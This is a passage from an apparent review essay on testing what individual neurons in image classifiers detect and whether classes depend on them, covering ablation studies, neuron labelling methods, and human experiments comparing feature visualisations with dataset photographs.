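The image generator can also cause a low activation rate. On a network trained on satellite images, the method's mean rate was 75%, and the generated pictures looked quite unlike real satellite images. Even with a high rate, the neuron may be responding to something other than the described pattern, because a generator prompted for a curly coat will usually draw a whole dog. Removing only the coat from an image would be more informative, if an editor could do so cleanly.

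### Most photographs activate the neuron only moderately

Images generated to match *LINE*'s labels activated the neurons more than control images did about 95% of the time. But across ordinary photographs, the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well its label fit the photograph averaged only about 0.05. A label can therefore correctly describe what strongly activates a neuron but barely help predict its activation on most photographs.

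In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this matters by setting each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recording the effect on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The effect combines the change in accuracy with the change in the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They then ranked the photographs by activation and added up the sizes of the effects, starting with the highest activation.

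| Photographs that activate the channel most | Share of its total effect, all layers | Share of its total effect, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of a neuron's top 100 photographs matters about seven or eight times as much as an average one, but they are so few that together they account for very little. An explanation based on these photographs therefore covers only a small part of what the neuron does.

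The size of this result depends partly on using zero as the replacement, which also caused problems in the digit classifier. Suppose a channel has an activation of 0.4 on 99 photographs and 4 on the hundredth, and the effect is proportional to the change in activation. Setting the channel to zero gives the hundredth photograph 9% of the total effect. Setting it to its mean, 0.436, gives that photograph 50%, because the activations on the other 99 barely change. Using the mean would probably have given the top photographs a larger share than in the table.

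Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single label:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1 in image) + w₂ × P(concept 2 in image) + …

For example, if the description is 3 × snow + 1 × dog, a photograph that almost certainly shows a dog and no snow gets a predicted activation of about 1, and one with both gets about 4. The probability that a photograph shows each concept comes from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A program fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training photographs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and then searches for a list of at most ten concepts.

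One channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and less strongly for dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the photographs with the highest activations missed the dogs.

To test the descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng used a second SigLIP model to predict activations on 10,000 new photographs. For ResNet-50, the correlation with the real activations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. They then replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and measured how much the loss changed. A score of 0 means the predictions work no better than using the neuron's mean activation on every photograph, and 1 means they are a perfect replacement. Their descriptions scored 0.07, and earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less, so even the best descriptions capture very little of what the neuron contributes to the network.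 Better descriptions would help, but Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation.

### Selective neurons that seemed not to matter

The second part of the claim, that the class depends on the neuron, has been in dispute since Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that favour one class are especially important. They measured each neuron's class selectivity:

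selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean over all the other classes. The result is 0 if every class activates the neuron equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images increased. In a network trained on MNIST digits, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to this increase, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to increase the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing others.

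Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or computing images that maximise a neuron's activation, may be misleading. If they are right, much of the work linking neurons to classes would start from the wrong neurons.

But as they acknowledge, a neuron can detect something useful without being selective for a class. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A neuron that fired equally for all six and never for vehicles would separate the two groups perfectly, yet its selectivity would be only 0.29. Removing it could easily do more damage than removing a neuron that fires only for frogs.

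### Damage that the average hides

A few months later, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy on each class separately. One neuron in a classifier for 365 kinds of scene fired for beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that fired for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

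Averaging over all classes makes such losses hard to see. If accuracy on one of 365 classes falls by 23 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. Some classes also improved slightly when a neuron was removed, which made the overall drop even smaller.

Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the largest drop in accuracy on any one class. For over half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing just that neuron lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. They confirmed that removing selective neurons did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others, but found that more selective neurons caused a larger drop on the worst-affected class. So the two studies mostly agree about what happens when a neuron is removed, and much of the conflict comes from what they measured. Accuracy on a particular class is the better measure for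 testing whether a neuron supports that class.

The largest of 365 per-class accuracy losses will be above zero partly by chance, because random changes in a few labels can lower accuracy on some class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by mixing the neurons' activations with a random rotation, removing one of the mixed directions, and rotating back. These removals have the same chance of producing a large loss in some class, but they lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing real neurons did.

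Studies still disagree about how closely a neuron's selectivity is related to the damage caused by removing it. Zhou and colleagues call selectivity a good predictor of the largest loss. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the correlation as relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22, and notes that many highly selective neurons were unimportant for every class. High selectivity is therefore a reason to test a neuron by removing it, but it doesn't establish that any class depends on that neuron.

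In another experiment, they tested the link between pattern and class directly. For each neuron, they measured how well its activation map matched each of 1,198 visual concepts, such as "bed". They then trained a small classifier on neurons from three copies of the network to predict from these matches which class would lose the most accuracy if the neuron were removed. On neurons from two other copies, its predictions were correct 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. This is strong evidence that what a neuron detects helps predict which class depends on it, although the prediction was wrong for most neurons.

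### Removing snow and mountains from a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied both parts of the claim in one network, a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. To label the neurons, they used network dissection. A separate program marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears in a set of photographs. For each neuron, the researchers take the 1% of positions with the highest activations and compare them with the positions that show the concept:

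IoU = positions in both sets / positions in either set

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a neuron fires strongly at 10 positions, airplanes cover 14, and 6 are in both sets, the IoU is 6/18, or 0.33.

Actual scores are much lower. The neuron that matched airplanes best had an IoU of 0.09, and the researchers counted anything above 0.04 as a match. Even a good match can score low because the method always uses 1% of positions, so a concept that covers only 0.1% of them can't score above 0.1. As a check, the researchers used the airplane neuron's peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes. This classified images correctly 85.6% of the time, with airplanes and other objects weighted equally, although the network had never had a class for airplanes.

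They then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, which has 512. For each class, they ranked the neurons by how much performance dropped when each was removed on its own. The four most important neurons for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
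| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results for the other classes were similar. On average, removing the 20 most important neurons lowered accuracy on a class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 percentage points.

The test in the middle column gives ski resorts and other scenes equal weight, so a damaged network that called everything a ski resort would score only 50%. The black widow experiment didn't have this safeguard. Bau and colleagues also ranked the neurons using training photographs and measured the damage using different ones, so the losses aren't an accident of the photographs used for the ranking.

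The evidence that these neurons matter because they detect snow and mountains is weaker. The researchers chose the neurons by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains obviously fit a ski resort, but houses and trees would seem to fit dozens of other scenes. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is better on this point because it tested whether the concepts predicted the damaged class.

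Bau and colleagues also found that a neuron can affect a class when its pattern is absent. They changed a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but the network labelled the result "bedroom". The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees fired less, and those for beds, heads and sofas fired more, in places with no bed, head or sofa. Across 1,000 such images, activations changed most in the neurons most important for the original class and the new one.

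### Training for or against selectivity

Removing a neuron shows how a trained network copes without it, but not whether the network needed to learn such neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied this by changing the training. They added mean selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. The study trained 20 networks for each setting and left out the output layer because its units have to be selective.

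In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes of small photographs (Tiny ImageNet), a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and a large reward cut it to about 25%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only two percentage points.

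The penalty might cause a network to spread a class detector over several neurons, so that each neuron looks unselective but a weighted sum of them is selective. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so this spreading doesn't explain the result, although the sums hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

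*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes this as a sign that studying class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring". That is reasonable advice for someone who wants to know what image classifiers need in general. It doesn't contradict the losses on bedrooms and waterfalls, because those came from ordinary networks that had learned selective neurons and relied on them. The experiment also penalised selectivity for whole classes, and a detector for wheels or fur can be useful to many classes.

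### Neurons that track noise

A neuron can have a clear, well-tested preferred pattern and still be a poor one to change. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision transformer that fills in hidden patches of radar images taken from satellites and aircraft. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a random amount and makes the network worse at filling in the patches.

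The researchers found 38 neurons that responded selectively to speckle and tested what these neurons detect. They rearranged the brightness values of a speckled image into a different spatial pattern. With fine-grained speckle, 37 of the 38 neurons still preferred this image to versions whose brightness values had a differently shaped distribution. So most of the response depends on speckle's skewed distribution, which has a long tail of dark values, and not on how the grain is arranged.

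Of the 38 neurons, 36 remained selective when patches were hidden. If these neurons were the route by which speckle did its damage, giving them the activations they have on a clean copy of the image should help. Singh and Krishna measured this with artificial scenes, for which they knew the right answer:

recovery = (restored score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

The score is the correlation between the network's reconstruction and the true image. Recovery is 0% if the change makes no difference and 100% if it undoes all the damage. The results come from several sets of scenes.

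| Neurons given clean activations | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 36 speckle-selective neurons | −2.5% |
| 64 first-layer neurons chosen by their estimated effect on the score | 44.1% |
| 64 first-layer neurons whose activations speckle changed most | 29.1% |
| 64 random first-layer neurons (three sets) | 0.2% to 5.1% |

"First-layer" here means the first MLP, which has 3,072 neurons. The researchers estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying its change in activation from noisy to clean by the gradient of the score. None of the 64 neurons they chose this way was among the 36 selective ones. When they gave these 64 neurons activations from a clean image of a different scene, with changes of the same size, the reconstruction got worse. So the neurons carry information about the scene, and restoring their clean activations doesn't work just because the change is large.

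The comparison is somewhat unfair because there are only 36 selective neurons, not 64, and they lie in different layers. But with equal numbers of neurons in deeper layers, choosing them by estimated effect recovered 18.8%, while choosing them by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

Singh and Krishna also restored the 64 useful neurons while holding the 36 selective ones at their noisy activations, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. The selective neurons therefore didn't have to change for the reconstruction to improve. The network may still need them, though, since a neuron held at its noisy value still contributes to the output.

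The 64 neurons are also not important for everything the network does. When the researchers used the same network to classify land cover, restoring these neurons made no clear difference. A neuron's importance always depends on the output being tested, so a result for one output may not apply to another.

### Why finding no effect is weak evidence

Even if a neuron supports class C, removing it can leave accuracy on C unchanged for several reasons.

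Accuracy may be too crude to show the effect of removing a neuron. If the logit for "boat" is 3 higher than the next highest logit and removing the neuron reduces that lead to 1, the network still answers "boat", so accuracy doesn't change even though the neuron supplied two thirds of the lead. Measuring the logit difference avoids this problem. The test photographs may also lack the neuron's pattern. For example, a set of sunny photographs can't show the effect of removing a fog detector.

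Leavitt and Morcos warn that removing one neuron may change little because other neurons may carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* mentions a study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed unhelpful when they removed neurons one at a time but mildly beneficial when they removed many together. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some neurons matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. The last group may include neurons that duplicate others.

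The amount of duplication depends on how the network was trained. Dropout, a common training method, switches off random neurons at every step, so the network learns not to rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, removing a single neuron from that layer did much less damage to any class, but removing one from the layer before did more. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy on their training images until the fraction of neurons removed exceeded the fraction dropout had switched off during training. The same removal test can therefore give different results for two networks that recognise the same pattern, just because only one was trained with dropout.

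Later layers can also compensate for the loss of a neuron that normally supports the class, as the experiments on CLIP suggested.

One remedy is to remove neurons in groups, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 possible pairs alone. Zhou and colleagues built each group one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron whose removal lowered accuracy on the class most. Removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

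A large drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than no drop, but it also needs checking. Suppose a neuron has no effect on the score for "setter" but strongly lowers the score for "spaniel". Without the neuron, the network may label setters as spaniels, so accuracy on setters falls. Accuracy on setters does depend on the neuron, but only because the neuron lowers the score of a competing class. Measuring the change in each class's logit separately would show this.

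### Testing both parts together

Ji and colleagues checked both parts of the claim for one neuron in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. As expected, removing it lowered accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. However, removing a neuron also removes its response to everything else. If this one also responded weakly to fur, the loss could come from the fur, which is the same problem as with the snow and the huskies.

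Editing the image has the opposite weakness. Removing the sand around the fiddler crab, for instance, would also have lowered the activations of any other neurons that respond to sand, so the class might have lost its support through those neurons.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by combining an edit with a hold like the one in the speckle study. Suppose editing the snow out of a photograph lowers the "ski resort" score by 2.0 relative to "bedroom". The researcher then runs the edited photograph again while holding the snow neuron at its activation on the original. If the relative score now falls by only 1.4, 0.6 of the original drop depended on the neuron's response to the snow. If it still falls by 2.0, the neuron's response made no difference on its own.

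Holding a neuron at its original activation can also reveal a duplicate that removing the neuron would miss. If either of two snow neurons is enough to support the class, holding one prevents any drop in the class score, but if the class needs both, holding only one doesn't reduce the drop.

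## What a maximising image says about natural images

Most of the tests in the previous section began with a label such as "snow". Many researchers rely instead on an image computed to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Such an image helps to explain a prediction only if its pattern also activates the neuron when it appears in ordinary photographs. Researchers have checked this by comparing activations inside a network and by asking people to predict activations from the images.

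### Different routes to the same class

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann, Bilodeau and colleagues tested the class units of InceptionV1, the last-layer neurons that output the logits. We know what these neurons detect because the training labels determine it. If the image computed to maximise the "cat" unit contains what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same channels in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat.

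To compare two images in one layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. In each layer they averaged it over three kinds of pair:

- s_same: two photographs of the same class
- s_diff: two photographs of different classes
- s_pic: a photograph and a computed picture of the same class

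They then put s_pic on a scale set by the other two:

normalised similarity = (s_pic − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if s_same is 0.30, s_diff is 0.20 and s_pic is 0.21, the normalised similarity is 0.1.

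In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the result was close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with the computed cat as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third, as expected, because the optimisation forces up the "cat" logit at the very end of the network. The experiment used ten random classes with ten pictures each, since comparing everything would have taken about 1,800 years.

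Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail this test by recomputing the two baselines on other photographs, including a collection that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Even in that collection, two photographs of the same class were much more alike than a computed picture and a photograph, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result. The computed pictures may still differ from photographs far more than any collection of photographs does.

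One weakness of the measure is that it compares activations position by position, so two images with the same ear in different corners count as dissimilar. This lowers the scores of photographs too, but it could affect computed pictures more because they tend to repeat a pattern across the frame. Averaging each channel over positions before comparing images would show how much this matters. Another weakness is that s_same and s_diff were almost equal in a few layers, and Geirhos and colleagues left out the layers where the gap was below 0.01.

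The check also covers only class units. Pictures for hidden channels, such as InceptionV1's floppy-ear detectors, might be a better guide to natural images because these channels lie closer to the pixels. For class units, the result means that the hidden channels that fire on the "cat" picture may not be the ones that support "cat" in photographs.

Passing the check wouldn't prove much either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a neuron responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the neuron responds to cows. Photographs that strongly activate a neuron pass automatically, and they have the same problem.

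Someone with access to a network can also change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images, so an outside auditor can't rely on the visualisations.

### Stronger than a photograph

One possible reason for the different routes is that the optimisation keeps raising a neuron's activation past the levels photographs produce. In an ordinary ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found that computed pictures usually activated neurons far more than any photograph did. In a version trained to resist adversarial changes, the two ranges were closer, and some photographs activated a neuron slightly more than its computed picture did.

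*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports the same effect in a model of the human brain. TRIBE v2 predicts scanner measurements of brain activity from the activations of a video network. Bladon and Bent computed still images that raise the predicted activity of one brain region relative to the rest of the cortex. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds mainly to faces, their image produced a predicted activity of 0.34, about four times the 0.08 produced by a photograph of a face. They compared the image with only one photograph and did not record anyone's brain activity.

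Bladon and Bent call a maximising image a super-stimulus. It can still point to the right category. The images for the face area, for example, contained eyes, noses and mouths, though the faces in the main figure look slightly better than they should because Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five with the clearest face they had ever produced. The images for a region that responds to places were less helpful. All five showed parallel lines, and someone who had only those images would probably have called the region a line detector.

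An image made for one region can drive another region more strongly than its target. The image for V3, an early visual area, produced a predicted activity of 0.18 in V3 and 0.25 in the neighbouring area V4, even though the optimisation penalised activity in other regions.

### What the two extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better visualisation method could guarantee good predictions. They treat a neuron as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image. They assume a perfect visualisation, which shows the user the images with the lowest and highest activations and the values of those two activations. The user may apply any rule to this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

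A crude rule that always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network, is piecewise linear or never decreases as its inputs increase. For any rule and visualisation, there is a function of the same type that has that visualisation and for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

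An "image" with a single pixel x between 0 and 1 is enough to show why. Take these two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 0.01x + 99 × ReLU(x − 0.99)

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions reach the same minimum at 0 and the same maximum at 1, so their perfect visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.9, f is close to its maximum and g is close to its minimum, so a user who has only the visualisation can't tell which extreme the activation is nearer to. At x = 0.99 the functions differ by 0.98, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.49 for one of them. g is simple enough for a network with one ReLU to compute.

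Knowing a limit on the function's slope would help. If the slope never exceeds 1, f is the only possibility. If it never exceeds 2, the activation at 0.9 must be at least 0.8, which rules out g, but the activation at 0.5 could still be anything from 0 to 1. A limit on the slope is therefore most useful close to the maximising image, and photographs are usually far from it.

With more than one pixel, even a plain weighted sum can be ambiguous. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. This happens because each pixel's value has fixed limits. If the optimisation instead limits the overall strength of the image, the best image for a weighted sum is a copy of its weights, as it is for first-layer neurons.

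The theorem rules out a guarantee over broad classes of functions, but it doesn't show that all or even most visualisations mislead. If a neuron behaves like f, someone who expects similar images to produce similar activations will predict it well. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the practical question of whether training produces more neurons like f or more like g. They point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but this doesn't show how often networks do.

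The theorem also counts errors on every possible input, including static that no camera would record. A researcher who cares only about photographs could accept a rule that fails on static.

Two functions can have the same ten top photographs and differ on nearly every other image, so dataset examples don't guarantee how a neuron responds to other images either. Yet people can use them to predict activations quite accurately. The lack of a guarantee is therefore a poor reason to prefer one kind of image over the other, and choosing between them requires experiments.

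### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on hidden channels. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The example images were either computed pictures or photographs from ImageNet.

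The ten participants were right 82% of the time with computed pictures and 92% with photographs, which were meant only as a simple baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without examples, they were right close to 50% of the time, the rate for guessing.

A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Experts did no better than people without experience of neural networks. In the first experiment, channels chosen for their clear pictures gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. The number of examples mattered more, with accuracy falling to about 65% for computed pictures and 73% for photographs when there was only a single strongly activating image.

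The computed pictures contain information, since 82% is far above guessing. But the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The example photographs also had an advantage because a person could match them to the new ones by general resemblance. If the examples show dogs on grass and one of the new photographs does too, the participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass.

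Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict what a network does on natural images. Their reply is fair if prediction is the only aim, but less convincing if the aim is to identify which pattern supports a class, because the dog and the grass then lead to different conclusions about the network.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in 2017 that optimisation separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel, made two copies, and covered a different region of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed one square to lower the activation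 as much as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Both copies show the same scene, so general resemblance is little help in choosing.

Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. Accuracy was about 67% with computed pictures, 66% to 67% with the different kinds of photographs, and 60% with no examples. The computed pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so a lack of effort or expertise can't explain the low scores.

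The 60% accuracy without examples is better than guessing because the photograph itself contains clues. For example, always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would be right about 63% of the time. The table shows the main results from both studies.

| Task | Computed pictures | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs, 18 examples | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
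| The same, second experiment | 72% | 91% | – |
| Two different photographs, one example | 65% | 73% | – |
| One photograph with different parts covered | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues also repeated the earlier task online with some of the original channels and again found that photographs were more helpful than computed pictures. This advantage therefore depends on the task. It disappears when a person must predict the effect of covering part of an image, but even then computed pictures aren't more helpful than photographs.

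The squares are a crude way to separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. A square over a dog's head hides the eyes, shape and fur together, so the experiment can't test whether a computed picture helps a person tell if the neuron responds to fur or to eyes. Olah and colleagues' claim may still hold for such fine distinctions, but these results don't support it.

### Larger networks are no easier

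Researchers developed the usual visualisation methods largely on InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with two different photographs on nine networks. There was reason to expect larger networks to do better, because they have more neurons and might not need to share them among unrelated patterns, and because networks trained on more images make decisions more like those of people.

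The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons and used the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

Neither a larger network nor more training images made the neurons easier to interpret. People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newer ConvNeXt and vision transformers did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than computed pictures in all nine networks, and computed pictures tended to help less in more accurate networks.

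Part of that last trend may come from the visualisation method rather than the neurons. The researchers automatically adjusted the method's most important settings for each network, but no generally accepted method for vision transformers existed. In Fel and colleagues' study of MACO, a method designed for newer networks, people also found a vision transformer the hardest of three networks to interpret, so an outdated method is less likely to be the whole explanation.

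The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an exception. Its computed pictures were much more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, although photographs were still better. This fits the theorem's exception for functions without steep slopes, because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in an image.

Geirhos and colleagues found another hint of this in the data for 84 InceptionV1 neurons. They started from photographs that already activated a neuron and measured the angle by which the gradient changed direction as the optimisation began. Neurons with smaller angles tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the score (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

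### Less extreme photographs

In the easy version of the task, the two new photographs are the ones in ImageNet that activate a neuron most and least. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested a ResNet-50 and CLIP's version of it with less extreme new photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activation, while keeping the same examples.

This small change sharply lowered accuracy when the examples were photographs, and lowered it almost to chance when they were computed pictures. The activations tapered off smoothly, as one would expect if a neuron behaved the same way just below the top of its range. They gave no sign that it responded to a different pattern there, which would have made the harder task unfair.

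This is the most worrying of the human results if the goal is to explain predictions, because Oikarinen and Weng's ablations showed that photographs with moderate activations account for most of a channel's effect on the network. A computed picture may help a person recognise the few photographs that activate a neuron extremely strongly but be almost useless for the rest.

### Newer methods on the same tests

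The tests above all used versions of the older Fourier method. Researchers have run the human tests on some newer pictures, but mostly on pictures for classes, where recognising the object helps a lot.

| Method | Human prediction | Comparison with natural images inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | Better than no pictures for class logits, in a task with covered regions | One layer, on five dog breeds |
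| VITAL | Better than other computed pictures in a similar choice task | One layer, on five dog breeds |
| Feature accentuation | Slightly better than the top photograph, for hidden channels | – |

The feature accentuation result is the most relevant to hidden neurons. Its test used photographs that did not resemble the top example, so it excluded the easy matches that helped photographs in the first experiment.

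Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with a choice task modelled on the MACO study, and VITAL did best. They also compared how the layer just before ResNet50's logits represents generated pictures and photographs of five dog breeds. On a two-dimensional map, the photographs formed five separate groups. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right groups, while those from the Fourier-based methods, which include MACO, landed together at one point, away from every photograph.

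That result casts doubt on the claim in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) that fixing the magnitudes ensures MACO's images lie in the space of natural images. Fixed magnitudes alone can't ensure this, since combining them with random phases produces cloudy noise. Still, a two-dimensional map of one layer can distort distances, and MACO also did poorly in Görgün and colleagues' other tests, perhaps because of its settings.

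The map resembles one step of Geirhos and colleagues' check, but the main evaluation of VITAL doesn't follow the pictures through all the layers. VITAL would probably do well on such a test, because it adjusts a picture until its activations match those of photographs in several layers. A fair test would use only the layers it doesn't match. Even then, VITAL could pass by copying an object's usual background along with the object, such as the grass around a cow.

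### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that nobody should use these pictures as proof. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would never be enough by itself, and recommended looking at dataset examples too. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence.

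The first half of this reply is right, since a hypothesis can come from anywhere if a good test follows. Some useful hypotheses came from computed pictures, such as the inverted "1" in the digit classifier. Computed pictures are most useful in cases like this, where the dataset lacks the pattern or always shows it with something else.

There is less evidence that simply placing the two kinds of image side by side helps. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested five photographs together with four computed pictures, expecting the combination to help, but accuracy was no higher than with either kind alone. Participants saw only nine images in total, so the computed pictures replaced some photographs, and the squares may have been too coarse to reveal a benefit. But if the two kinds complemented each other strongly, some gain should have appeared.

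Both kinds also come from the top of the neuron's range, so combining them doesn't show where the response stops, but adding photographs that barely activate the neuron does. Gu and colleagues found that such photographs improved an AI model's predictions for sparse autoencoder features. The table gives the model's accuracy for DINOv3, with two more datasets and two more kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
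|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Low-activation photographs helped on every dataset. The edited images, which show a photograph with the feature raised or lowered, helped less on birds and cars and reduced accuracy on ImageNet. They aren't maximising images, so this doesn't directly test the usual pairing, but it shows that adding computed images to photographs can make predictions worse. The text descriptions did worst on three of the four datasets. The same AI model had written them from top photographs, so turning the images into words lost information that the model could otherwise use.

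A researcher who wants to know what a neuron does on natural images should start with photographs from across its activation range, including some that don't activate it. The researcher can then use a maximising image to guess what those photographs have in common, or to find a pattern they don't contain. If the image contains stripes, for instance, the researcher can add and remove stripes in ordinary photographs and measure the activation, without assuming that the maximising image is typical of anything.
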